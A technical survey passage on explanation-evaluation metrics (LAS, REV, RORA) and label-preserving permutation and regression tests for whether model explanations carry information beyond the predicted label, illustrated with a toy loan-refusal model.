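1. A small model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. An attribution method finds the words it relies on, averaged over the dataset, and those above a threshold count as leaking. A small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so it should rely on shortcuts.
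2. A language model rewrites the leaking words once for each possible label.
3. The reader trains on all the versions together, with a penalty that pushes it towards predictions that work equally well on each.
4. The score is the log-probability that this reader gives the label, minus the log-probability from a reader that has only the question.

Deleting the words that leak the label would not work, because the gaps can reveal what was there. In English, for instance, a gap before a verb in an unexpected form suggests a missing negation.

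One short rationale shows how much the scores can differ. For the question "Where are old pictures kept?", a model that had the correct answer wrote "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept." Chen and colleagues report the first three scores for this rationale. The RORA value is illustrative and assumes that the reader gives "attic" a probability of 0.40 from the question and 0.42 after learning to ignore leaks.

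| Score | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LAS (gain for this case) | 1 | The reader was wrong without the rationale and right with it |
| RQ | 0 | The reader did equally well or badly with and without it |
| REV | 0.34 | The rationale made the label about 1.4 times as probable as the restatement did |
| RORA | 0.05 | log 0.42 − log 0.40 |

The model had been given the correct answer, so LAS and RQ were testing for the same label, and their results differ only because their readers had different training. The sentence is close to a bare restatement, so its REV score should be about zero, yet it is slightly higher than the score of a human-written rationale (0.32) which explains that a space shuttle is a vehicle designed for travelling to space. A REV score for a single rationale is therefore weak evidence.

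Unlike I(E; X | Ŷ), all four scores measure how much an explanation helps a reader predict the label when the reader also has the input, or a sentence built from it. But the input fully determines the model's output, so an ideal reader who knew the model would need no help. These scores can credit an explanation of a prediction only because real readers can't always work out the model's output from the input themselves.

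### How the scores compare with each other and with people

Hase and colleagues found explanations that did well on recovery and badly on LAS in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When Google's language model T5 wrote explanations without conditioning them on its answer, the reader still predicted 93.72% of its answers correctly, but LAS was −15.83 points. The few explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the reader. Human explanations scored 98.36% on recovery and 4.31 points on LAS.

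Three authors then took the reader's place for 600 cases. Their judgements of which explanations leaked the label correlated fairly well with the automatic judgements (a rank correlation of 0.53). The correlation for the gain itself was only 0.29, so LAS is better suited to comparing large sets of explanations than to judging a single explanation.

Chen and colleagues compared REV with LAS and RQ on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions with human-written rationales. LAS and RQ gave high scores to bare restatements, and REV gave them low ones. Crowdworkers also rated four sources of rationales on 230 questions. Their ranking matched REV's: human rationales first (0.79), then those a model wrote for the correct answer (0.78), those it wrote after choosing its own answer (0.58), and those it wrote before choosing one (0.56). LAS and RQ ranked the last two in the opposite order.

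REV did much worse when *RORA* tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. The human rationales in StrategyQA list relevant facts. *RORA* tested these rationales with and without the answer added, along with restatements and bare statements of the answer. A good score should rank both versions of the human rationales above the restatements and bare statements.

| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ | Human rating |
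|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 | |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 | |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 | |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 | |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 | 2.69 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 | 2.32 |
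| Written by Llama 2 7B | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 | 1.16 |
| Written by Flan-T5 Large | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.39 |

Only RORA passes, because REV gives its highest score to the answer alone and RQ gives it the joint highest. For individual rationales, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RQ ranks the four language models in the same order as people do, so its weakness is specific to copies of the answer.

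The type of question probably explains much of REV's uneven record. A reader can usually tell from a restatement whether the answer to a yes/no question was yes, so a good rationale has nothing to add. The answer to a multiple-choice question is harder to infer from a restatement. When *RORA* repeated the test on ECQA, human rationales scored well above restatements on REV (0.284 against 0.013). RORA's own scores for copies are low but not always close to zero. On ECQA, restatements scored 0.325, against 1.30 for human rationales.

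Agreement with people also depends on what the experimenters asked them. In both studies, crowdworkers rated how much a rationale added beyond restating the question and answer, the quality REV and RORA are meant to measure. Hase and colleagues instead collected general quality ratings on a five-point scale. The best predictor of those ratings was whether the explanation leaked the label, and LAS did not correlate well with them. People who haven't been told to look for new information seem to like explanations that reveal the answer.

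### A leak in the order of sentences

An explanation can leak the label through the order of its sentences as well as through its words. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) noticed that every ECQA rationale explains the correct option first and then rejects the others, so a model could learn to pick whichever option the first sentence is about.

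T5 trained without rationales answered 53.32% of the test questions correctly. With rationales for only 5% of the training questions, it scored 93.94% on test questions whose rationales were in their original order. The same model scored 76.66% when the sentences of each test rationale were in random order, so about 17 points depended on the order. A model trained on reordered rationales got about 86% on both versions. Much of the benefit therefore remains without the original order, though some of it may come from sentences that name the correct option.

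This experiment only reorders sentences within each rationale. Each question keeps all the content of its own rationale, so the result cannot show whether that content goes beyond the label. The result does suggest a possible gap in RORA, which rewrites words that leak the label but keeps the sentences in order. RORA's score of 1.30 for ECQA's human rationales may come partly from sentence order.

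### When the reason implies the label

The main objection to this view is that a good reason often implies the label. In the two-flag example, the bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment or whose debts exceed the limit. "You missed a payment" is a true and specific reason, and it implies refusal. A small model trained to predict decisions from explanations would learn that the phrase appears only in refusals, so a method that removes whatever predicts the label would remove the reason too.

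The objection does not apply to I(E; X | Ŷ), which holds the label fixed and removes nothing. A refusal leaves three equally likely combinations of flags, or 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the applicant missed a payment reduces these to two, or 1 bit. The reason therefore implies the label but still adds 0.585 bits of information about the flags.

Hase and colleagues likewise say that leaking does not make an explanation bad. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, which is why LAS sorts explanations by leakage instead of penalising it. Sun and colleagues agree that leakage does not make a rationale less useful to people, and they also show that some rationales help without leaking. They hand-sorted 1,221 human rationales from CoS-E, an older dataset for the same kind of question. Rationales that gave background knowledge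 without revealing the answer raised accuracy from 40.68% to 59.89%, again after training with 5% of the rationales, though this estimate is rough because there were only 59 of them. Rationales that leaked the answer and added no knowledge raised accuracy from 46.80% to 89.03%.

The objection is stronger against RORA. The defence of RORA is that the small model can detect only shallow cues, and that the rewriting step tends to restore any harmless word the model flags. The results on StrategyQA support this for human-written facts, which scored 0.121 without leak protection and 0.115 with it. For GPT-4's rationales, however, the score fell from 0.501 to 0.283, and the scores for the other three models' rationales also fell by more than a third. The human rationales list facts without drawing the conclusion, while a model's rationale may include an argument for one. The protection could therefore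 have removed leaks, reasons or both, and the scores cannot show which.

*READER* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate an explanation from its label. It describes a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives a rationale. A second model could recover the verdict from the rationale almost perfectly, and the rationales remained highly predictive after the researchers masked the words "AI" and "human". The remaining signal might come from real evidence about the text or from stock phrases that go with each verdict.

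Leaks may also do harm. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning that models wrote with and without the answer in view. When models saw the answer, the share of texts that stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning rose by 20.8 percentage points. Other models also learned less well from the texts written with the answer in view. An early answer can suggest that the model is justifying a conclusion instead of deriving it.

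### Predicting the model's next answer

Some researchers still use the older kind of score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) follows Hase and colleagues in training a reader to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measures how much information a model's reasoning adds in support of its answer. It reports that this measure closely tracks whether a reader of the reasoning picks the same answer, which makes it close to a test of whether the answer can be recovered from the reasoning.

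Much of the work in 2026 changes the question the reader has to answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the output being explained, from counterfactual simulation. In the latter, the reader sees the input, the output and the explanation, then predicts what the model will do with an altered input. For example, a reader might learn that a bank's model refused an applicant who had missed a payment, then have to predict its decision if that payment had been on time. The reader already has the original label, so an explanation that only repeats it adds nothing, and nobody has to remove the reason to keep it from leaking the label.

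*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this with a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain, which is how much a model's explanation of its own answer helps another model predict the first model's behaviour on related inputs. The explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, in which people and language models predict follow-up answers before and after seeing the explanation.

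The new tests still depend on how well the reader predicts without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the reader can bypass the explanation. If it can already guess the answer, even a good explanation will appear to add little. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to behave as their explanations say. This raised a reader's accuracy without any explanation from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered the gain score. A model can therefore score worse partly because it has become more predictable, even if its explanations are no less accurate.

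## Swapping explanations between cases with the same label

An experimenter can give the reader an explanation from another case with the same predicted label, instead of comparing readers with and without an explanation. If a bank's model refuses two applicants, swapping explanations that only repeat the decision does not mislead the reader, but swapping descriptions of the applicants' finances leads to mistakes about both of them.

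A label-preserving shuffle randomly swaps explanations among cases with the same predicted label. Every refused applicant, for example, still has an explanation of a refusal, so the shuffle destroys only the information about each case beyond its label.

### The test step by step

The experimenter needs a set of cases, each with a predicted label Ŷ and an explanation E, and a question about the input, such as whether the applicant missed a payment, with a known answer Q. The reader sees the label and explanation and answers the question.

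1. Group the cases by predicted label.
2. Give the reader each case's label and its own explanation, and record a score, such as the share of correct answers.
3. Within each group, put the explanations in a random order and hand them out again. Any order may come up, including one in which some cases keep their own explanation.
4. Score the reader on the shuffled pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, for instance 999 times.
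6. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as good as the original) / (B + 1)

If none of 999 shuffled scores matches the original, p is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001. The 1 is added to both counts because the original order is one of the possible orders. Without it, 20 shuffles with no match would give a p-value of zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding the original order to the random draws gives the same formula. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives the formula for shuffles drawn without repetition. The smallest p-value it can give is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles.

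### Why the p-value is valid

The null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same predicted label Ŷ, the explanation E is independent of the answer Q to a question about the input X, or E ⊥ Q | Ŷ. An explanation that only copies the label satisfies this for every such question. Rejecting the hypothesis for even one question is evidence that the explanation carries information about the input beyond the label, or I(E; X | Ŷ) > 0.

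Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the model has refused three applicants. Their three explanations can be assigned in six ways, all equally likely because the explanations are unrelated to the answers. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. The original order is therefore another random draw, and its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores. The chance that it lands in the top 5%, giving a p-value of 0.05 or less, is at most 5%. Ties can only make the p-value larger.

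*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this procedure a local permutation test, which works for any discrete confounder, a third variable that may affect both variables being tested. Here the confounder is the predicted label. If the experimenter shuffled explanations across all cases, some approved applicants would receive explanations of refusals, and even explanations that only repeat the label would seem to lose information. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) calls permuting within groups a simple and well-known fix for this problem.

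The argument assumes that the cases are independent. If one applicant applied five times with nearly identical forms, the explanations will resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the null hypothesis, and the experimenter should keep only one of them. The argument also assumes that the reader was not trained on the pairs used for scoring. A reader that has memorised those pairs will do worse on any others, even if the explanations only restate the label in different words. To prevent this, the experimenter can train the reader on separate cases or repeat the training for every shuffle.

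### The loan example

In the loan example, the model refuses anyone who missed a payment (a = 1) or whose debts exceed a limit (b = 1). A reader who sees only the verdict can guess the value of a correctly 75% of the time.

A reader of Explanation 2 repeats the value of a that it reports and is always right. After the shuffle, this reader is still right about every approved applicant, since a is 0 for all of them. Among refused applicants, two thirds have a = 1 and two thirds of the explanations report a = 1, but the two no longer go together. They agree with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so the reader's overall accuracy is

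1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5/9 = 0.667

This is worse than the 0.75 that the verdict alone would give, because the reader relies on an explanation of someone else's case. Shuffling lowers accuracy by 0.333, but the explanation adds only 0.25 to the accuracy available from the verdict. The same applies to any yes/no question when the reader repeats the answer in the explanation. If a fraction q of a group has the answer "yes", a reader given shuffled explanations is right with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is never more than the larger of q and 1 − q, which is the accuracy of the best guess from the label.

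Training a new reader on shuffled pairs corrects the overstatement. The new reader learns that the reports are uninformative for refused applicants, so it guesses 1 for all of them, and its accuracy returns to 0.75. It must see the verdict as well as the report. Otherwise it can infer the verdict only from the swapped report, and its accuracy cannot exceed 0.667.

| Explanation | Question | Own explanation | Shuffled, frozen reader | Shuffled, retrained reader |
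|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict in varied wording (Explanation 1) | Is a = 1? | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a (Explanation 2) | Is a = 1? | 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| "Narrowly" or "clearly" refused | Are both flags 1? | 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| c, whether the applicant applied online | Is c = 1? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A frozen reader, which the experimenter does not retrain, still gives a valid p-value if it learned from separate cases. An experimenter can therefore reasonably use a frozen reader for the p-value and a few retrained readers to estimate how much the explanation adds. With small models, retraining every time is practical. *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2017) used 250 shuffled datasets per test and trained a new classifier on each. The full search, which included many other training runs, took between six seconds and 56 minutes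 per dataset.

An effect can also have a small p-value and still be mostly unspecific. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined a direction in the activations of the language model Llama-3.2-3B that was supposed to represent a cue in the prompt. Erasing this direction changed the model's behaviour. As a control, the study fitted a second direction in the same way but with scrambled cue labels. Erasing the real direction had a clearly larger effect in all three runs, but erasing the control direction produced 61% to 76% of that effect. The two edits were similar in size, so larger control edits do not explain the result.

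### Choosing the question and the groups

The test cannot work if the reader only has to name the predicted label from the explanation. Explanations are swapped only between cases with the same label, so each explanation keeps its label after every shuffle. Every shuffled score therefore equals the original, and p is 1 however informative the explanations are. The test can work if the reader also sees the application, because a swapped explanation may contradict it.

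Grouping by the true class causes the opposite error, because a group with one true class can contain several predicted labels whenever the model makes mistakes. Suppose applicants fail to repay exactly when their debts exceed the limit, so that the true class is b. The model then wrongly refuses people who missed a payment but would have repaid. Among applicants with b = 0, it refuses the half with a = 1 and approves the rest. If the experimenter shuffles explanations within this group, Explanation 1 no longer matches the verdicts. The score of a reader who answers "a = 1" for every refusal falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so Explanation 1 seems to add 25 points even though it only copies the label.

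Even with the right groups, an explanation can pass the test by reporting something that played no part in the decision. In the table, reporting c raises the reader's score on the question about c from 0.5 to 1. Asking only about facts that affect the decision avoids this problem.

That may still not be enough, because a report of c also helps the reader guess a if the two are correlated. The experimenter can then swap explanations only among applicants who share both a verdict and a value of c. An explanation that reports only c is the same for everyone in such a group, so it cannot pass the test. But each additional fact held fixed makes the groups smaller.

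The choice of score also matters. "Narrowly refused" and "clearly refused" don't help the reader guess the value of a correctly more often, but they would increase a score based on log-probabilities by 0.189 bits, because every clearly refused applicant has a = 1.

### When confidence passes for content

An explanation can repeat the model's confidence as well as its label. In the table, "narrowly refused" and "clearly refused" easily pass the test when the question is whether both flags are 1. To test whether an explanation adds anything to the label and confidence together, the experimenter has to swap explanations only between cases that match on both.

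This is simple when there are only a few levels of confidence. All narrow refusals have the same confidence report, so swapping them changes nothing. Explanation 2 still passes, because half of the narrowly refused applicants have a = 1 and half have a = 0. Its reader's accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75, the best possible from the verdict and confidence alone.

Most models output confidence as a continuous number, such as 0.8731, which few other cases will share. The usual solution is to sort the cases into bins, such as 0.85 to 0.90. But as Berrett and colleagues explain, this removes the guarantee on the p-value. Confidence still varies within a bin, so an explanation that copies it can be related to the answer there, even if it adds nothing beyond the exact confidence. Narrower bins reduce the problem but leave fewer cases to swap in each bin.

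Their conditional permutation test shuffles across all cases instead of within bins, and makes some orders more likely than others so that the shuffled variable keeps its relation to the confounder. This requires a model of how the shuffled variable depends on the confounder. Independence is symmetric, so the experimenter can shuffle the answers and leave the explanations in place. Predicting a yes/no answer from the label and confidence may take only a logistic regression, which is much easier than modelling the distribution of whole-sentence explanations.

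Let q(Q | Z) be the probability of an answer given the label and confidence, which together make up Z. The probability of each order π is proportional to

q(Q_π(1) | Z₁) × q(Q_π(2) | Z₂) × … × q(Q_π(n) | Z_n)

For example, suppose the model refused one applicant with confidence 0.95 and another with confidence 0.55, and exactly one of them missed a payment. Among similar refusals, 90% of applicants at the higher confidence and 50% at the lower missed a payment. The weight for assigning the missed payment to the first applicant is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the weight for the second is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The test therefore assigns it to the first applicant in 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% of shuffles. An explanation that only repeats the model's confidence will tend to fit the shuffled answers as well as the real ones.

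The formula for the p-value stays the same, and the test is valid if q is correct. If q is only approximately correct, false positives become more common, and Berrett and colleagues prove a limit on the increase that depends on the error in q. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by a theorem they cite, no test for continuous variables can limit false positives under every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis and still detect even one alternative better than chance.

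In November 2026, Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, proposed a method that shuffles without regard to the confounder. Such a shuffle normally gives invalid p-values, because it breaks the relation between the shuffled variable and confidence. Their solution is to change the score. One version works as follows for a single numerical dimension of an explanation:

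1. Predict the dimension from the label and confidence, and keep the error for each case.
2. Predict the answer from the label and confidence, and keep those errors too.
3. Multiply the two errors for each case to get R.
4. Compute the score √n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R), where n is the number of cases.
5. Shuffle the dimension across all cases, repeat its prediction, and compute the score again with its new standard deviation.

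Shuffling breaks the dimension's link with confidence, but in large samples, dividing by the standard deviation still gives the original and shuffled scores the same bell-shaped distribution under the null hypothesis. The p-value is valid at any sample size if the shuffled dimension is unrelated to the answer, label and confidence. Otherwise, it is valid only in large samples, and only if the predictions are accurate enough and remain stable when refitted to shuffled data. Ai and Niu give conditions for this stability for several common methods, including ordinary linear regression and the lasso. They developed the test for single numbers, so it suits one dimension of a vector better than a written explanation, and a reader's accuracy cannot serve as the score.

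### Small groups and forbidden orders

Explanations can't be swapped within a group of one, and small groups limit how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common and Explanation 2 is always right. Two thirds of the refused applicants have a = 1, and swapping explanations between two of them changes nothing, so the next table counts only arrangements that a reader could tell apart.

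| Applicants | Refused | Distinct arrangements | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 6 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 12 | 9 | 84 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 12 | 495 | 0.002 |

With eight applicants, even a perfect explanation cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. More shuffles don't help, since they only repeat the same 15 arrangements. An image classifier with a thousand classes could have many groups too small to contribute. The experimenter has to collect more cases, and should report how many of them had another case in their group to swap with. Merging several labels into one group would make the groups larger, but the shuffle would then destroy label information, as it does when the experimenter groups by true class.

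An experimenter may also forbid shuffles with fixed points, where a case keeps its own explanation, so that every case receives another's, but this makes the p-value invalid. Suppose the only group contains two refused applicants, their explanations are random noise, and ties are impossible. The only permitted shuffle swaps the two explanations, so all 999 shuffles are identical. The original order scores higher than the swapped one half the time, and p is then 0.001. A p-value that low should occur in at most one test in a thousand, but here it occurs in half of them. If fixed points are allowed, about half the shuffles reproduce the original order, so p cannot fall much below 0.5.

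The theorem that Ai and Niu use for exact validity requires the permitted orders to form a subgroup. The original order must be permitted, and carrying out two permitted reorderings in a row must produce another permitted one. Requiring every case to move violates both conditions, so the p-value is no longer exact. The error is usually small in a large group of cases, because a random order leaves only one case in place on average.

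### A shuffle within positions

The same design works for confounders other than a predicted label. In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas used it in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* to check whether a probe was only detecting position in a text.

They had two language models reason step by step about questions from 25 tasks and saved the internal vector at each word or word fragment. They then inserted each vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question without writing out its reasoning. A vector counted as "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and as "failed" otherwise. They trained a linear probe to distinguish recovering vectors from failed ones and tested it on new questions. Its average AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one, was 0.84 for LLaMA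 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by working out the position alone. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the "recovering" and "failed" labels among vectors at the same position and trained a control probe on the shuffled labels. The shuffle left each position's success rate unchanged but randomized which questions were labeled as successes there. The control probes reached only 0.552 and 0.532 on average.

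Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control's, was positive for all 50 probes, with means of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success. The weakest result was for Qwen on a causal judgement task, with a selectivity of 0.042. That probe's AUROC was only 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across subsets of the questions, so its positive selectivity is weak evidence.

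An alternative control gave every vector at a position the same random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by recognising positions. The control scores were higher, at 0.615 and 0.599. Selectivity fell to 0.221 and 0.197, and was slightly negative for the causal judgement task. This control measures how well a probe can learn position alone. The within-position shuffle is closer to the question of interest because it keeps the real success rates.

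The within-position shuffle also moves labels between easy and hard questions, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would still have positive selectivity. Vectors from the same piece of reasoning are also strongly correlated, so they are not individually exchangeable, and repeating this shuffle many times would not give an exact p-value.

### Shuffles that test something else

Several other tests in machine learning shuffle data, but they destroy different relations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), introduced the data randomisation test, which permutes the training labels. Experimenters train one network on the real labels and another on the permuted ones, until the second has memorised more than 95% of its training labels. They then compare the two networks' explanations for the same images. Explanations that depend on what a network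 has learned about how images relate to labels should differ.

Gradient maps and GradCAM changed substantially. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Adebayo and colleagues compare its output to an edge detector's, which requires neither a model nor training data. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes that the test could apply to any type of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure, although the reported uses all involve scores for input features.

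Data randomisation tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned, while the label-preserving shuffle tests whether it carries information beyond the label, so the two can give opposite results. A label copy fails the shuffle because all copies of the same label are identical, but it passes data randomisation, because a network that has learned random labels makes different predictions and its copies change with them. An edge map fails data randomisation because it doesn't depend on the model. It still shows the outlines of a particular image, so it passes the shuffle: a reader answering questions about that image would do much worse with the edge map of another image from the same class.

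Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) scrambled messages during training in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Two artificial agents played simple games in which each could send a message before acting. In the scrambled version, each agent received a random message instead of the one the other had sent, so the sent messages could not influence the other agent. The agents' messages still carried information about their own next actions. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 with real ones.

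This happened because the agents' messages and actions came from the same hidden layers, which had already separated situations by the action to take. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a separate network for messages, the figure dropped to 0.028. A model that produces its label and its explanation from shared layers might also learn to copy the label into its explanation, even if no one trained it to do so.

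Lowe and colleagues also warn against removing messages only at test time, because a network may fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the messages were useless. A label-preserving shuffle reduces this risk because each swapped explanation is a real one for the same label. The risk remains if the reader also sees the input, because that input and the swapped explanation may never have occurred together in training.

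Swapping explanations without regard to the label makes results harder to interpret, because an example can receive an explanation for a different answer, and a drop in accuracy could then come from lost label information. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) swapped the explanations in worked examples given to a language model before a question. Random swaps within a dataset had mixed effects, while explanations from a different dataset consistently lowered accuracy. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) shuffled explanation maps across images before training, so the model could learn what the maps generally look like but not how a map relates to its image.

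Concept bottleneck models need a different check. They predict concepts such as "black wings" from an image, then predict the image's class from those concepts alone. The concepts leak if their values carry information about the class beyond whether each concept is present. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (November 2026) retrained several of these models after permuting the concept labels across all training images. The permuted labels carried no information about the images or their classes, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should have done no better than chance.

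Two models with yes/no concepts scored 0.010 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where chance is 0.01. LF-CBM, a label-free model whose concepts are continuous scores, reached 0.653, almost the same as with the real concepts. Hundreds of continuous values can identify the class whatever the concepts are named.

Park's other test replaced the models' own concept predictions with the correct ones. For LF-CBM, this meant setting each concept score to its average over training images with the same label, which removes the variation that could carry hidden class information. The replacement raised a standard yes/no model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.620 to 0.751 but sharply lowered LF-CBM's. Some of LF-CBM's drop may come from unfamiliar inputs, since no real image has average scores for every concept. A shuffle avoids this by using only scores from real images.

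Experimenters can also shuffle the values within a single explanation, so that each attribute gets another's value. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) did this with two models that compute their predictions from learned attributes. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy fell by 87.6 points for FLINT-g but by only 0.5 for SENN. SENN's predictions hardly depended on which attributes were active, so a list of its active attributes would explain little about its decisions.

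Finally, an experimenter can shuffle each dimension of a vector separately among cases of the same class. Here the classes are defined by the property that the reader has to predict. The shuffle preserves each class's average and each dimension's own relation to that property, but removes correlations between dimensions within a class. This tests whether the reader relies on combinations of dimensions. Neuroscientists do the same with recordings of many neurons, shuffling each neuron's responses across repetitions of the same stimulus.

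The scrambled version of Explanation 2 depends entirely on such a combination, because its two bits differ exactly when a is 1. If the experimenter shuffles each bit separately among applicants with the same value of a, the accuracy of a reader who compares the bits drops from 1 to 0.5. The shuffle doesn't change Explanation 2, since all applicants with the same value of a have the same report.

Henelius and colleagues used this method to find which input features a classifier combines. They kept some features together and shuffled the others separately within each class, then checked whether a retrained classifier did as well as the original. In artificial data where two features were informative only as a pair, they found the pair with two kinds of classifier. With naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, every grouping worked equally well. On a dataset of 653 credit applications,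 a random forest performed about as well after they shuffled all 15 features separately, while a support vector machine did so only when four of them were kept together.

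## Regressing learned dimensions on input features

A label-preserving shuffle shows whether an explanation helps a reader answer a chosen question. If the explanation is a vector, an analyst can also use feature regression to study what makes each of its numbers vary. The regression predicts a learned dimension from known features of the input. For the bank's model, an analyst could predict the 17th number in an internal vector from the applicant's missed payments, debts and use of the online form.

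A linear probe does the reverse, predicting one chosen property from the vector. The two methods measure different things and can lead to different conclusions. In the loan example, the model refuses anyone with a missed payment (a = 1) or excessive debts (b = 1). Suppose a dimension encodes how many of these two problems an applicant has. The value of a explains half of that dimension's variance, but someone who sees only the count guesses a correctly no more often than someone who sees only the verdict.

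The usual score is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean. The analyst should compute it on held-out cases, because a regression with many predictors can fit noise in its training data. As Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, R² can be negative on held-out cases, which is often a sign of overfitting.

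### Why the label has to come first

Suppose a dimension D is a pure label copy, so that D = Ŷ = a OR b. It equals 1 for three quarters of applicants, and its variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. An analyst who regresses D on a and b gets the line

D ≈ 1/4 + a/2 + b/2

The line predicts 0.25 for applicants with no flags, 0.75 for those with one and 1.25 for those with both. The true values are 0, 1 and 1, so every prediction is off by exactly 1/4 and the mean squared error is 1/16. Therefore

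R² = 1 − (1/16) / (3/16) = 2/3

Two facts about the applicant explain two thirds of the variance in a dimension that only copies the verdict, because the verdict itself depends on those facts. If the copy also varies with style, represented as random noise with a variance of 3/16, R² falls to 1/3, which still looks like evidence of content.

The solution is to enter the predicted label first and report how much R² rises when the features are added. For the label copy, the label alone gives an R² of 1 and the features add nothing. A dimension that copies a is always 0 among approved applicants and averages 2/3 among refused ones. Its variance is 1/4, and the variance left unexplained by the label is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/6. The label therefore gives an R² of 1/3, and the features add 2/3.

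| What the dimension reports | R² from the label | R² from a and b | R² from all three | Gain from a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted label | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Number of flags, a + b | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Whether exactly one flag is 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| c, whether the applicant applied online | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there are more than two classes, the analyst should enter a separate yes/no predictor for each class. A single predictor coded 0, 1, 2 would force the label's effect to be linear, and the features could then account for any part of that effect that isn't linear.

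The gain in the third row comes only from confidence, since the number of flags distinguishes narrow refusals from clear ones. Entering each confidence level along with the label reduces that gain to zero, but the dimension that encodes *a* still has a gain of 1/2.

A true gain above zero means that the dimension carries information about the input beyond the label. A gain of zero is much weaker evidence that it carries none. The dimension in the last row encodes c and does not just copy the label, but its gain is zero because c was not among the predictors.

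### Dividing the variance among correlated features

Subtracting one R² from another is the basis of variance partitioning. With two groups of predictors, it divides the explained variance into a share unique to each group and a shared part:

shared = R² (first group) + R² (second group) − R² (both)

For the label copy, the label's unique share is 1/3, the features' is 0, and the remaining 2/3 is shared, so the misleading R² of 2/3 was entirely shared variance. For the dimension that encodes a, the features' unique share is 2/3, the label's is 0, and the shared part is 1/3.

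The same problem arises between correlated features. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a study of people watching natural scenes, in which the scenes' meaning predicted activity in low-level visual areas of the brain. Meaning and motion are correlated in such scenes, and when the regression included both, it no longer used meaning to predict activity in those areas.

Unique shares can also understate a feature's importance, because two nearly identical features each have a unique share close to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses features of the language model GPT-2 XL to predict brain activity. All the features together reached an R² of 0.092. Semantic features uniquely explained 0.048 and lexical features 0.000, while 0.026 was shared. The other features could therefore replace the lexical ones, but the lexical ones may still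 predict quite a lot by themselves.

The shared part can even be negative. For example, the dimension that encodes whether exactly one flag is 1 equals 2Ŷ − a − b. Regressing it on the label and both flags gives an R² of 1, while the label alone gives 1/3 and the flags alone give 0. The shared part is therefore 1/3 + 0 − 1 = −2/3. A negative value means that the predictors explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately.

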